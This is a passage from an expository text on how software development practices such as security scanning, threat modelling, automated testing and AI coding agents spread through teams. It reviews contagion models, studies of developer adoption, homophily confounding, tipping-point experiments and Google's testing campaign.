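A rule can therefore persuade people to adopt a practice when their colleagues' adoption alone never would. A developer with R at 0.7 and γ at 0.6 would hold out even if everyone else adopted, but a penalty of 0.25 for not adopting lowers the developer's threshold to 75%.

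A small change in set-up can spread a practice through a whole team. In the team of 20 described earlier, scanning stopped at five developers because the next group needed six. Suppose a simpler set-up lowers everyone's threshold by one colleague, except for the two who already needed none. The first five adopt as before, five adopters are now enough for the next five, and ten are more than enough for the rest. An evaluation of the new set-up would show 15 extra adopters, although the set-up changed each person's attitude only slightly and the rest of the effect came from colleagues' influence.

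If developers adopt a practice only after two of their contacts have, a rule can replace some of the ties between teams. With two teams of ten, three well-placed ties were needed to carry scanning from team A to team B. If the company requires one person in team B to scan, one tie is enough. The developer in team B with that tie sees one adopter in each team and starts scanning, and then everyone else in team B has two adopting teammates. Requiring two people to scan would make the ties unnecessary. This would be a reason to give every team its own security specialist, provided the others can see the specialist using the practice.

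In Katriel's two-stage model, better tools can raise p, the chance of adopting at the first contact. If each adopter makes five effective contacts before leaving, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the long-run share of staff using an established practice only from 56% to 60%. At p = 0.2, however, the critical mass falls to zero, and above that value the practice can spread from a handful of users. The extra adoption in companies that already have the practice would hardly seem to justify the expense, but the main benefit of better tools would be in companies where nobody has started using it.

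A rule can also bring about adoption without any contact. If it brings in non-users at a rate m, the equation for simple contagion becomes

A′ = βA(1 − A) + m(1 − A) − μA.

Without any influence from colleagues, β is zero and adoption settles at m/(m + μ). This is 80% if people stay four years on average and the rule takes an average of one year to reach each non-user. Simple contagion also gives 80% if each adopter makes five effective contacts before leaving, so we cannot infer the cause from the final level alone.

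Adoption gets halfway to its plateau in under seven months under the rule, but takes more than four years through contagion starting from 1% of staff. Even speed may not distinguish the two, because a rule that a company introduces one department at a time can also produce a slow, S-shaped curve.

Withdrawing the rule would reveal more. If the rule alone drove adoption and existing users carry on until they leave, adoption falls from 80% to 40% in a little under three years as newcomers replace them. If colleagues now pass the practice on at the rate in the contagion example, adoption stays at 80%. The strict threshold model gives a similar result for the team of 20. Once all of them scan, each has 19 colleagues who scan, which is more than even the most reluctant needed under the old set-up, so that set-up could return without anyone stopping.

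PyPI's move away from signing is the nearest thing to a test of whether the practice can continue without a registry's encouragement, but it is a poor one. Only 1.2% of the files published there between 2015 and 2023 were signed. Few maintainers would therefore have seen enough others signing to keep doing it themselves.

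## Do developers adopt because their colleagues do?

A developer who starts scanning her code after several colleagues have may be copying them, following the same manager, or acting on a concern for security that led her to join that team. The contagion models apply only if influence explains at least some of the pattern. The 28 interviews described earlier can't distinguish between these explanations, so surveys and usage records are a useful check.

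### Interviews and a survey on security tools

Researchers at North Carolina State University first interviewed 42 professional developers about security tools. All the developers whose employers required the tools used them, and all those who didn't look for information about new tools used none. Developers seldom learned about tools from one another, but when they did, it was effective in getting them to adopt the tools.

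The interviews could not show which influences mattered most. In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) ran a two-round survey to measure this. The first round went to developers at 14 companies, where 64 respondents used security tools at least occasionally and 130 never or almost never did. To find more users, the researchers then wrote to five mailing lists for users of such tools. Many replies seemed to come from automated programs, so the researchers discarded 313 that had taken less than five minutes. That left 61 respondents from this round, 59 of them users.

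They asked people to rate their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, and found 39 statements that predicted the use of security tools, some of which are in the table. The odds are the chance that a person uses security tools divided by the chance that she doesn't, and each figure is the factor by which the odds multiply for each extra point of agreement.

| Statement | Odds multiplied by |
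|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 |
| People here who use them have more prestige | 3.16 |
| I often learn about them from other developers | 2.44 |
| I often learn about them from managers here | 2.41 |
| Security is very important for the software I work on | 1.49 |

If a developer who is neutral about the first statement has a 30% chance of using security tools, one who agrees with it has a 66% chance. One extra point of agreement that security is very important for her software would raise the chance only from 30% to 39%. In NC State University's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers*, Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called the top two predictors "peer influence and corporate culture".

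The answers don't establish "peer influence." A developer who already uses a scanner has more reason to watch how others use it, so use could lead to observation. The sampling probably also exaggerates the link between the two. Nearly half of the 123 users came from the mailing lists, but only two of the 132 non-users did, and members of a list about a security tool can hardly avoid seeing what others do with it. The lists don't explain the whole link, however, because Witschey and colleagues kept only statements that had already correlated with use in the company sample.

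When the researchers put all the statements into one model, having seen others use the tools remained the strongest significant predictor, multiplying the odds of frequent use by 3.69. But finding it easy to observe others at work was now associated with lower odds (an odds ratio of 0.34). This may be an artefact of how the researchers filled in missing answers, since the negative effect was smaller and no longer significant when they tested the two statements without filling any in. The expectations of superiors dropped out of the combined model, while automatic analysis of the developer's code stayed in. The result for automatic analysis is partly circular, because the survey counted people as frequent users if a tool scanned their code automatically, and some of them had not decided to use it.

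### First use of a coding agent at Microsoft

The survey relied on people's memories and had no list of everyone who could have adopted. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had such a list and daily usage records. They followed Microsoft software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as GitHub Copilot CLI spread through the company. An engineer types an instruction in a text window, and the tool's AI agent runs the necessary commands with some independence.

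To study people who faced the same choice, they left out two large divisions with broad access to a rival tool, Claude Code, along with anyone else who had or had once had a licence for it. They also excluded engineers who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. Everyone else contributed one observation a week until the week of first use, then dropped out of the model of first use. That model therefore estimates the chance of starting in a given week among people who have not yet started:

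log odds of first use = week + division + engineer's characteristics + exposure.

The week term controls for anything that affects all engineers at once, such as a holiday, and the division term controls for lasting differences between divisions. The characteristics are career stage, years at Microsoft, how many code changes the engineer had been submitting, and earlier use of Copilot in a code editor.

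Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured three kinds of exposure over the previous 14 days: the share of an engineer's review partners who had used the tool, the share of people under the same second-level manager (her manager's manager) who had used it, and whether her own manager had used it. Review partners were colleagues with whom she had exchanged at least three code reviews before the study began. The researchers counted use as sustained if an engineer was active on at least five of the first 14 days. The table compares exposed engineers with those who had no exposure of that kind.

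| Exposure | Odds of first use | Odds of sustained use |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of review partners used it | 54% higher | Rose similarly |
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager used it | 216% higher | 66% higher |
| Direct manager used it | 82% higher | 22% higher |

Suppose an engineer with no exposure has a 2% chance of trying the tool in any week. For an engineer with many users under their second-level manager, odds that are 216% higher would make that chance about 6%. If nothing else changed over 16 weeks, 28% of unexposed engineers would try the tool, compared with 63% of those with many users under their second-level manager and 39% of those with many users among their review partners instead.

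Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use spread mainly through social networks. The gap between review partners and the wider group makes this less certain. One would expect influence to be stronger among review partners, who read each other's work, than among people under the same second-level manager, who may hardly know each other. But the wider group does share a boss, a budget and often a product. If a second-level manager urged everybody to try the tool, the model would attribute the resulting use to exposure to colleagues, because the division term covers a much larger unit and the week term covers the whole company.

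The gap may be a measurement artifact. An engineer may have only four review partners, so a single user among them makes the share 25%, and such a noisy measure tends to understate a real effect. The two groups also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one an effect comes from. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar engineers to cluster together, and that a manager's use might reflect a directive.

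Trying the tool and keeping it had partly different causes. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on at least 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but all groups with earlier experience had 12% to 15% lower odds of sustained use, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 2,257 employees of a consulting firm. Each extra point on a scale of psychological safety (feeling able to ask questions and make mistakes without being punished) was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI tools. Among users, psychological safety did not predict how often they used the tools or how long they had been using them.

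Copilot CLI is a productivity tool, and its benefits appear quickly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that early adopters of the two command-line tools merged 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. The benefits of safety practices are harder to see, so colleagues' influence on adopting them could be weaker, or it could be stronger because developers have less evidence of their own to go on. The Microsoft data aren't enough to determine which is true, and two weeks of use is too short to tell much about whether a practice would last for a year.

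The share of a developer's colleagues who have adopted a practice can't be used to test for complex contagion, because it doesn't show how many have adopted. A quarter could be one review partner out of four or ten out of 40. To see whether developers need several adopting contacts before they adopt, researchers would have to plot an exposure-response curve, which shows the chance of adopting for each number of adopting contacts. In simple contagion with a small chance per contact, the curve is almost a straight line, because the second adopter adds about as much as the first. In complex contagion with a threshold of two, it stays flat from zero to one adopter and jumps at two.

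### Choosing between two R packages

A third study, *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (Ma, Mockus and colleagues, 2019), looked at open-source developers, who mostly have no common employer. It covered about 7,000 projects in R, a statistical programming language, that had each adopted one of two rival tools for handling tables of data. The tools were data.table, which is known for speed, and tidy, a family of packages with a common design. For each project, the researchers reconstructed the situation just before it first installed either tool.

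Projects were more likely to choose tidy if their authors had worked with tidy's developers or were among them. A one-standard-deviation increase in this closeness raised the estimated chance of choosing tidy from 42% to 49%. Closeness to data.table's developers made no significant difference. If collaborators generally influenced such choices, closeness should probably have mattered for both, although Ma and colleagues suggest that the tidy community may simply be more sociable.

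Other signs of popularity mattered too. With 1,870 more projects already using data.table, the estimated chance of choosing it rose from 58% to 65%. With six more highly rated questions about it on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the chance rose to 87%. Developers who find a tool through a search engine are responding to other people's adoption, but not through anyone they know. Practical needs also played a part, since projects with C code, which programmers often use for speed, were more likely to choose data.table.

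Every project in the study adopted one tool or the other, so the results concern which tool developers choose rather than whether they adopt one at all. The alternative to a safety practice is usually to do nothing. The measure of closeness also covers only the tools' authors and people who had worked with them. It leaves out ordinary users, from whom most developers would have to pick up a practice.

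### How adopters can cluster without influence

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, can produce all of these patterns. Suppose half of a company's developers are careful. Careful developers have a 60% chance of adopting a scanner and the others have a 10% chance, whatever their colleagues do. Each developer has four close colleagues, each of whom has an 80% chance of being the same type. The table shows what a researcher who could not see the types would find.

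| Adopters among her four colleagues | Chance that she is careful | Chance that she adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 17% |
| 1 | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 71% | 45% |
| 3 | 91% | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 59% |

Nobody in this company influences anyone else's decision to adopt. Even so, a developer surrounded by adopters is more than three times as likely to adopt as one with none nearby, because developers with adopting colleagues are more likely to be careful themselves. The second adopting colleague even seems to raise the likelihood of adoption more than the first, which a researcher could mistake for complex contagion.

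Shared circumstances have the same effect. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, meaning that connected people are exposed to the same outside causes. Suppose a manager's talk raises adoption in one group to 40% while a similar group without a talk stays at 5%. In the pooled data, developers with many adopting colleagues will be far more likely to adopt, even if each person responded only to the talk. A breach that alarms one product team would produce the same pattern. Psychological safety might too, if several developers on a team where mistakes are acceptable each decide alone to adopt.

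Apparent influence can shrink a great deal when researchers try to remove these effects. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone service launched in 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. The raw data strongly resembled contagion. The percentage of contacts who had adopted the service was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

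Aral and colleagues used 46 characteristics, including age, location, phone use and the kinds of web page people read, to estimate each user's chance of having a friend who had adopted. They then paired users who had such a friend with users who were equally likely to have one but did not. In the first two weeks, users with at least one adopting friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users without one, but only about three times as likely as the users they were paired with. Over the whole period, they found that the usual methods overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. Influence could explain at most half of the adoptions among users with an adopting friend.

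Matching also changed the shape of the exposure-response curve. Each additional adopting friend seemed to matter more than the last with random comparisons, but added about the same or less with matched ones. The larger a person's group of adopting friends, the more alike they all were, as in the example of careful developers. Any claim that developers need several adopting colleagues before adopting could be wrong for this reason if it rests only on usage records.

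Even matched estimates may be too high, because researchers can match people only on what they have measured. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) inferred people's preferences from their earlier adoption decisions and matched on those. This reduced the estimated influence significantly more than matching on other observable characteristics did.

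Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that the problem is general. They begin with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they share a love of thrills that made them friends, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is about to collapse.

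The proof shows that Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. What Joey did yesterday is evidence of his hidden taste for thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence of Ian's taste, which affects what Ian does today. Controlling for everything the researcher has observed does not remove this link, and neither does following the two friends for longer or adding a third.

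A well-known attempt to separate influence from shared tastes used one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while shared tastes might seem to have the same effect in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced one another but preferred to name friends with middling tastes. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated effect was still larger from the named friend to the person who named them.

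They also showed that the opposite error is possible, where influence looks like an effect of people's own traits. In another simulation, people started with random choices and copied their neighbours, who were mostly of the same social type. Eventually a person's type predicted her choice, although type had no effect on it. Similarly, some of the attitudes that seem to explain the use of security tools might only indicate which group a developer belongs to, and so which habits she picked up there. Homophily is therefore a reason to distrust estimates of influence, but it doesn't show that influence is absent.

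Researchers can separate influence from similarity if they can measure whatever links the hidden trait to behaviour or to the ties between people. The link to ties is easier to measure in a company than among friends. If a rota assigns code reviewers, a careful developer is no more likely than anyone else to get a careful reviewer, so similarity can't explain why she adopts a practice after her reviewer has. But most teams choose reviewers for their knowledge or let developers pick them.

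### Why simple contagion can look complex

Even when influence is real, researchers can mistake its form. Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, model a population divided into groups in which a behaviour spreads at different speeds. Within each group, every new adopter adds the same amount to the rate at which others adopt, as in simple contagion. If i people have adopted, the rate for each remaining person is λi, where λ depends on the group. When a researcher pools all the groups, the rate becomes

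i × the average λ of groups that have i adopters.

That average rises with i, because groups with many adopters are mostly groups where the behaviour spreads easily. The pooled rate therefore rises faster than the number of adopters. A trend that appears in pooled data but vanishes or reverses within every subgroup is called Simpson's paradox.

Suppose each adopter persuades a given colleague at a rate of 1% a month in reluctant teams and 5% in receptive ones. If 90% of teams with one adopter are reluctant and 90% of teams with five are receptive, the average adoption rate across teams is 1.4% a month with one adopter and 23% with five. Five adopters seem to have about 16 times the effect of one, although within any team they have exactly five times the effect.

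In the main example of Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, groups have 20 members and λ ranges from 0.01 to 10, with low values far more common. Their formula gives a pooled rate more than 160 times as high at seven adopters as at five, which looks like a sharp threshold, although the rate within any one group is only 1.4 times as high. Software teams are unlikely to differ a thousandfold in how easily they take up a scanner, so the illusion would be milder, but the example of reluctant and receptive teams shows that a fivefold difference is enough to matter. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023) describes a similar bias that arises when researchers don't know how easily a contagion passes in each setting.

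Practices that help one another spread create the same illusion. *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (Hébert-Dufresne et al., 2019) showed that interacting simple contagions can be impossible to tell apart from complex contagion. Suppose developers who already write automated tests adopt scanning more easily, and both practices spread through single contacts. The more of a developer's colleagues scan, the more likely it is that testing has also reached her team, and so the more easily she adopts scanning. A researcher who records only scanning would conclude that she needed several colleagues to scan before she would adopt it. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025), a review of such interactions, raises the question of whether researchers can measure how a contagion works without controlling for everything it interacts with.

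Researchers can partly avoid the pooling problem by following the same team as its adopters increase from one to five, because the team's lasting receptiveness then cancels out. This fails if the team changes during that time, for instance by getting a keener manager. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* instead tries to classify each adoption as spontaneous, simple or complex from the history of the adopter and her contacts. The method generally worked on simulated data, but its accuracy depended on how strong each mechanism was.

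"Simple" and "complex" may also not be fixed properties of a practice. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* models people who choose between an old norm and a more convenient new one. At each step, a randomly chosen person either copies a neighbour or compares how much she would gain from each norm, given that a norm benefits her only when others follow it too. The model has one parameter for how often people copy (conformism) and another for how much better the new norm is, but no individual thresholds.

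Both simple and complex contagion appeared anyway. When the new norm was much more convenient and conformism was low, random long-distance ties sped up its spread, as in simple contagion. When the advantage was small, a few such ties helped but more slowed it down, as in complex contagion. More conformist populations took longer to reach a critical mass but then switched faster. If developers behave this way, they might adopt a convenient licence template after one contact does, but wait for several contacts to take up threat modelling before starting it themselves.

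The researchers suggest using such patterns to classify how real norms spread, but warn that a pattern does not prove that people follow the corresponding rule. Their own model, for example, produces the pattern associated with complex contagion without requiring anyone to have two contacts who have adopted the norm.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the three studies of developers assigned adopting colleagues at random. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* points out that experiments can avoid the problem of homophily. Centola randomised only the shape of the network, but a company could randomise how many adopting contacts each person has.

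A company running this experiment would choose a practice that few of its developers use, such as threat modelling, and randomly divide its teams into four groups. The first group would get no demonstration. In the second, one trained developer per team would show the practice to each teammate once. In the third, one trained developer per team would show it to each teammate twice. In the fourth, two trained developers per team would each show it to every teammate once. Managers, rules and tools would have to stay the same throughout. The table shows how many extra teammates would adopt the practice under each explanation, assuming a 10% chance of adoption at first contact in the simple and two-stage models and a threshold of two in the complex model.

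| What each teammate sees | No influence | Simple contagion | Two-stage contagion | Complex contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One colleague, once | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| One colleague, twice | 0% | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| Two colleagues, once each | 0% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

Real results would be less tidy, but the comparisons would still be informative. If teams with a trained developer adopted the practice no more often than teams without one, homophily and shared circumstances would be the likelier explanation for the clusters in ordinary data. Comparing the last two rows separates complex contagion from the other models, because teammates see two demonstrations in both, but from one colleague in one row and two in the other. If a second demonstration by the same person adds much more than the first, that favours two-stage contagion. Researchers would also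 have to check months later who still used the practice.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 19%, the experiment would need about 240 untrained developers in each group, and more in practice because teammates' decisions are not independent. A company the size of Microsoft could manage that, but a smaller one would have to combine its results with those of other companies.

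When a company can't randomise, an accident that affects only some people can help. Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, used the weather to study about 1.1 million runners. Rain in one city keeps runners there at home but has no direct effect on their friends in a dry city, so if the friends also run less, influence is the likely reason. Aral and Nicolaides found that running was contagious, but complex contagion did not explain the pattern. For security scanning, the nearest equivalent might be a scanner failure in one office. If colleagues elsewhere, whose scanners still work, also scan less that week, similarity and a common manager would be poor explanations.

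## Can the same practice settle at either a low or a high level?

In simple contagion, colleagues influence one another, but adoption has only one stable level. The threshold and two-stage models can be bistable, meaning that adoption settles at a low or a high level depending on whether it starts below or above a critical mass. If real teams are bistable too, a few months of support could establish a practice permanently by pushing adoption past the critical mass. Otherwise, adoption will eventually settle at the same level with or without the support.

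### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of bistability would be similar teams, working under the same conditions, that end at different levels because they started at different levels. If a practice is bistable, a small push near the critical mass should also cause a large jump in adoption, and adoption should stay high after the push ends. Researchers disagree about how much of this to require before calling a change a tipping point. Krueger and colleagues contrast a definition that includes gradual change with a stricter one that requires feedback, a threshold and persistence. They add that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point.

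A split between high-adopting and low-adopting teams is weak evidence of bistability, in which the same practice can settle at either a high or a low level. Suppose two teams each have ten developers. In each team, one developer will wait up to 1 minute per code change for a security scan, another up to 2 minutes, and so on up to 10, regardless of what the others do. In team A a scan takes a minute and a half, so nine developers scan. Team B works on an older, larger program where a scan takes eight and a half minutes, so only two do. A survey would find 90% adoption in one team and 20% in the other, which could be mistaken for bistability even though the difference comes entirely from scan time.

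A temporary push would show that each team has only one stable level of adoption. If a manager made everyone in team B scan for three months and then dropped the requirement, eight developers would stop and the team would return to 20%. A faster scanner would raise adoption to 90%, but only while it stayed fast. The teams' levels differ because scanning takes longer in some teams than in others.

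Krueger and colleagues describe a similar problem in the study of tropical vegetation. At intermediate rainfall, some places are forest and others savannah. Ecologists take this as a sign of two stable states, partly because they have identified a feedback that could maintain each one. Grass fuels fires that kill tree seedlings, while a closed canopy shades out the grass. Even so, the existence of two stable states is disputed. Surveys of software teams usually lack both matched conditions and a demonstrated feedback.

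A sudden jump in adoption can also happen without bistability. If all ten developers would accept a wait of up to five minutes, cutting the scan from six minutes to four takes adoption from zero to ten, even if the developers don't influence each other. Slowing the scan back to six minutes returns adoption to zero. With bistability there would be hysteresis, meaning adoption could stay high even after the scan slowed to six minutes again.

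*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of hysteresis. In its model, people choose between working alone and relying on AI, they tend to copy whoever is doing better, and those who rely on AI gradually lose their own skill. On a scale where working alone at full skill is worth 1, most people switch to AI when its basic benefit rises to about 0.93, but they don't switch back until it falls to about 0.33. Between those values, a population can settle at either low or high AI use. The model is purely theoretical, but a similar loop is plausible for threat modelling, since a team that stops doing it may lose the skill and find it harder to resume.

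A practice can also persist without peer influence. A scanner may take three hours to set up and almost no effort after that. If a visiting engineer sets it up for all ten developers in a group, they may keep using it for years, even though none of them would have set it up alone and none is influenced by whether the others use it. Use then lasts because each person's set-up is done, not because the group has passed a critical mass. One sign of this would be that new hires, who have to set up the scanner themselves, don't adopt it.

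### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small committed group could overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. Each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates, whom the other members could not identify, all began typing a different one.

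In the five groups where confederates made up 21% of members or less, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other members were using it, rising to 100% where confederates made up 31%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

The researchers explained this with a model in which each person uses the name she has heard most often in her last 12 interactions, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. The chance that she has heard the new name at least seven times out of 12 rises about 20-fold, from 0.07% when 15% of her partners use it to 1.4% when 25% do. Each person who switches raises that chance for the others. In simulations of large groups, the new name takes over once the share of people committed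 to it passes about 24%.

This is good evidence of a jump after a small push, although ten groups, none with between 21% and 25% confederates, can't show exactly how sharp the jump is. It doesn't show that the new name would persist, because the confederates kept typing it until the game ended, as Centola and colleagues explain in their supplementary materials. Their model implies that a fully converted group would keep the new name, because neither name is better than the other. A safety practice is different because a developer who gives it up saves time straight away.

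### When a group stays stuck

The experiment by Andreoni and colleagues came closer to testing persistence and also showed when a group stays with a norm that no longer suits it. The 1,020 student participants played in 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each period, randomly matched pairs chose blue or green. Blue paid more at first, so everyone settled on it. Then the payoffs changed for one participant after another, until everyone would have earned more with green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

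Write b for the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p for the largest possible penalty. A person who doesn't expect to influence anybody will switch once the share who have already switched reaches

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

Suppose a new practice would save each developer on a software team two hours a month, but a developer who was the only one to follow it would lose up to five. The threshold is then 30%. If that loss is ten hours, the threshold is 40%.

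In the laboratory, five of the six societies with a threshold of 23% switched to green, as did all six at 30%, but none of the six at 43% did. Participants in another six societies chose the penalty themselves and set it so high that the threshold averaged 40%. Five of those six societies stayed with blue. People who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty, which made it even harder to switch to green, although everyone would have benefited from the change.

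Andreoni and colleagues also kept the threshold at 43% and tried other ways to get societies moving.

| What they changed | Societies that switched, out of six |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A poll on which colour people preferred | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 4 |
| Fewer people in each society | 3 |
| A reward for the four people who chose the winning colour longest | 3 |
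| Instant feedback on what others were choosing | 1 |

With only six societies in each row, a difference between three and four could easily be chance, but a difference between none and five would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The poll result is the best laboratory evidence for bistability here because the payoffs were the same with and without the poll, it took place only once, and the societies that switched were still choosing green in the final periods. Everyone already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by convincing people that others would act, though any information it added would mean that conditions were not quite the same.

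A company could copy this with little effort by asking developers whether they would do threat modelling if their colleagues did, and publishing the answer. Showing how many developers already use a practice is riskier. Instant feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, because people saw at once that almost nobody was joining them. Making use visible can help when a fair number of developers already scan, but a dashboard that shows only one user may discourage others from starting.

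The reward for early switchers produced a group of pioneers in every society, but the switch spread in only half of them. The reward gave nothing extra to people slightly less willing to go first, and a cascade needs those people to switch too. Prizes for security champions could have the same weakness.

### Why there is no single critical share

Centola and colleagues did not expect their well-known 25% figure to be universal. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* reports published estimates from 3.5% to 40%. A 2026 simulation paper, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, puts the typical range for conventions at 20–30% and notes that group structure and the way people think both affect the figure.

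The size of the committed group needed to change a convention depends heavily on how much people remember. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, just over 10% is enough when people remember only their last four interactions, but it takes about 40% when they remember 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) simulated a memory of 25 interactions and found that a minority of 31% succeeded but one of 30.8% failed. Preferences also matter, and less than 10% is enough if people like the new option twice as much as the old one.

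*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeated the naming test with groups of language models in place of people. The share of the group needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Names that the models already favoured took a larger share to overturn.

A manager who trains a quarter of the staff because of the 25% figure would be relying on a number from a face-naming game. Most developers have released software for years without threat modelling, which they find a chore. These models imply that both facts should push the critical share above 25%, though nobody has measured it.

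Evidence from outside the laboratory is much less consistent. Berger and colleagues, in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, conclude that there is no foolproof way to trigger tipping and that attempts have had varied results. The longest-running field research concerns American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the share of black residents passed some level. According to Krueger and colleagues, early studies found no universal tipping point, while later ones found a different point for each city. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping became less closely tied to racial attitudes and more closely tied to whether residents had housing options elsewhere. Even a real jump can therefore depend on costs and opportunities that a model of social influence leaves out.

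### Do security practices reinforce one another?

In software, the closest thing to evidence of a self-reinforcing high level comes from Python packages. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) compared 303 repositories that had a security policy file with 376 that did not. All belonged to packages with at least one published vulnerability advisory. The comparison used ten OpenSSF Scorecard checks, leaving out the one for the policy itself. Projects with a policy scored significantly higher on seven of them. The table gives average scores out of 10 for some of the ten checks.

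| Check | With a policy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | 7.49 | 4.04 |
| Tool that updates dependencies | 7.02 | 3.19 |
| Static analysis | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Branch protection | 3.53 | 1.69 |
| Fuzzing (testing with random inputs) | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| Licence | 9.45 | 9.24 |
| Free of known vulnerabilities | 7.45 | 7.43 |

One practice could lead to another. A maintainer who invites private reports of security weaknesses may receive some, grow worried and enable static analysis. If enough practices supported one another like this, a project could settle with either most of them or hardly any.

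The first row of the table suggests a more ordinary explanation. The maintenance check mainly measures recent activity, and adding a short text file is unlikely to revive a dormant project. It is far more likely that projects write policies because they are already active.

Most projects score near 0 or 10 on the activity check, so about 75% of those with a policy are active, compared with 40% of the rest. If the other practices depended only on activity, and dormant projects never had them, projects with a policy would average about 1.9 times the score of the rest on those practices. This is roughly the largest gap that activity alone could explain. The actual ratio is 2.2 for update tools and 3.4 for static analysis, so the two groups must also differ in some other way.

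Reinforcement is one possible explanation, but more careful maintainers, paid staff or more demanding users would produce the same pattern. In *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain*, Termphaiboon, Kula and colleagues (2025) re-examined 460 of these projects and found that those with a security policy relied directly on six other packages on average, compared with just over four for the rest, so they already had more use for an update tool.

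Termphaiboon and colleagues also found that 184 of the 211 projects with a policy were older than GitHub's support for such files, which dates from May 2019. Half of the 184 had started before mid-2012. Researchers could therefore check these projects' histories to see whether other practices appeared before or after the policy. If static analysis usually came first, the policy can't have caused it. If it came later, reinforcement would be more plausible, though a new, keener maintainer might have added both.

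Having the file is also weak evidence that a project follows the practice it describes. In 58 repositories, people posted 787 security-related issues publicly after the project had asked for private reports. Even if the practices do reinforce one another, bistability requires the effect to be strong enough to hold a project at the high level, and a single set of scores can't show that.

### Google's campaign for automated testing

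Automated testing at Google is the best-known case of engineers deliberately seeding a practice across a company. Developers write small programs that check whether the rest of the code still works. Most of these tests guard against ordinary bugs rather than attacks.

A case study by the publisher IT Revolution traces the campaign to the team behind Google's web server, which had adopted a strict testing policy and wanted the rest of the company to follow. An informal group of engineers, the Testing Grouplet, then spent about five years promoting the practice. They ran training courses, set up a certification scheme called Test Certified, and posted a one-page newsletter, *Testing on the Toilet*, in the company's bathrooms. The Google Testing Blog credits a small group with getting every project to take responsibility for its testing.

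Testing may reinforce itself. Abseil's *Testing Overview*, a chapter by Google engineers, notes that each new test is added to a shared pool that everyone on the team can run. A developer who joins a well-tested project therefore gets more out of running tests than one who starts with none. But she might also rely on her colleagues' tests and write none of her own.

Most of this is what participants and admirers recall, but researchers did measure the newsletter's effect. In *Do Developers Learn New Tools On The Toilet?*, Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019) statistically estimated its causal effect from six years of data on the tools that thousands of Google developers used. They also interviewed or surveyed 382 people. They concluded that the newsletter was generally effective at increasing the use of development tools. That supports the claim that publicity works, but it doesn't show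 that testing had a critical mass.

*Google Test Certified*, a secondary source from Continuous Delivery 2.0, reports that more than 1,700 projects registered for the certification scheme and more than 1,200 reached one of its five levels. These figures can't show a jump in testing without the total number of projects at Google or a record of how much testing the projects did beforehand.

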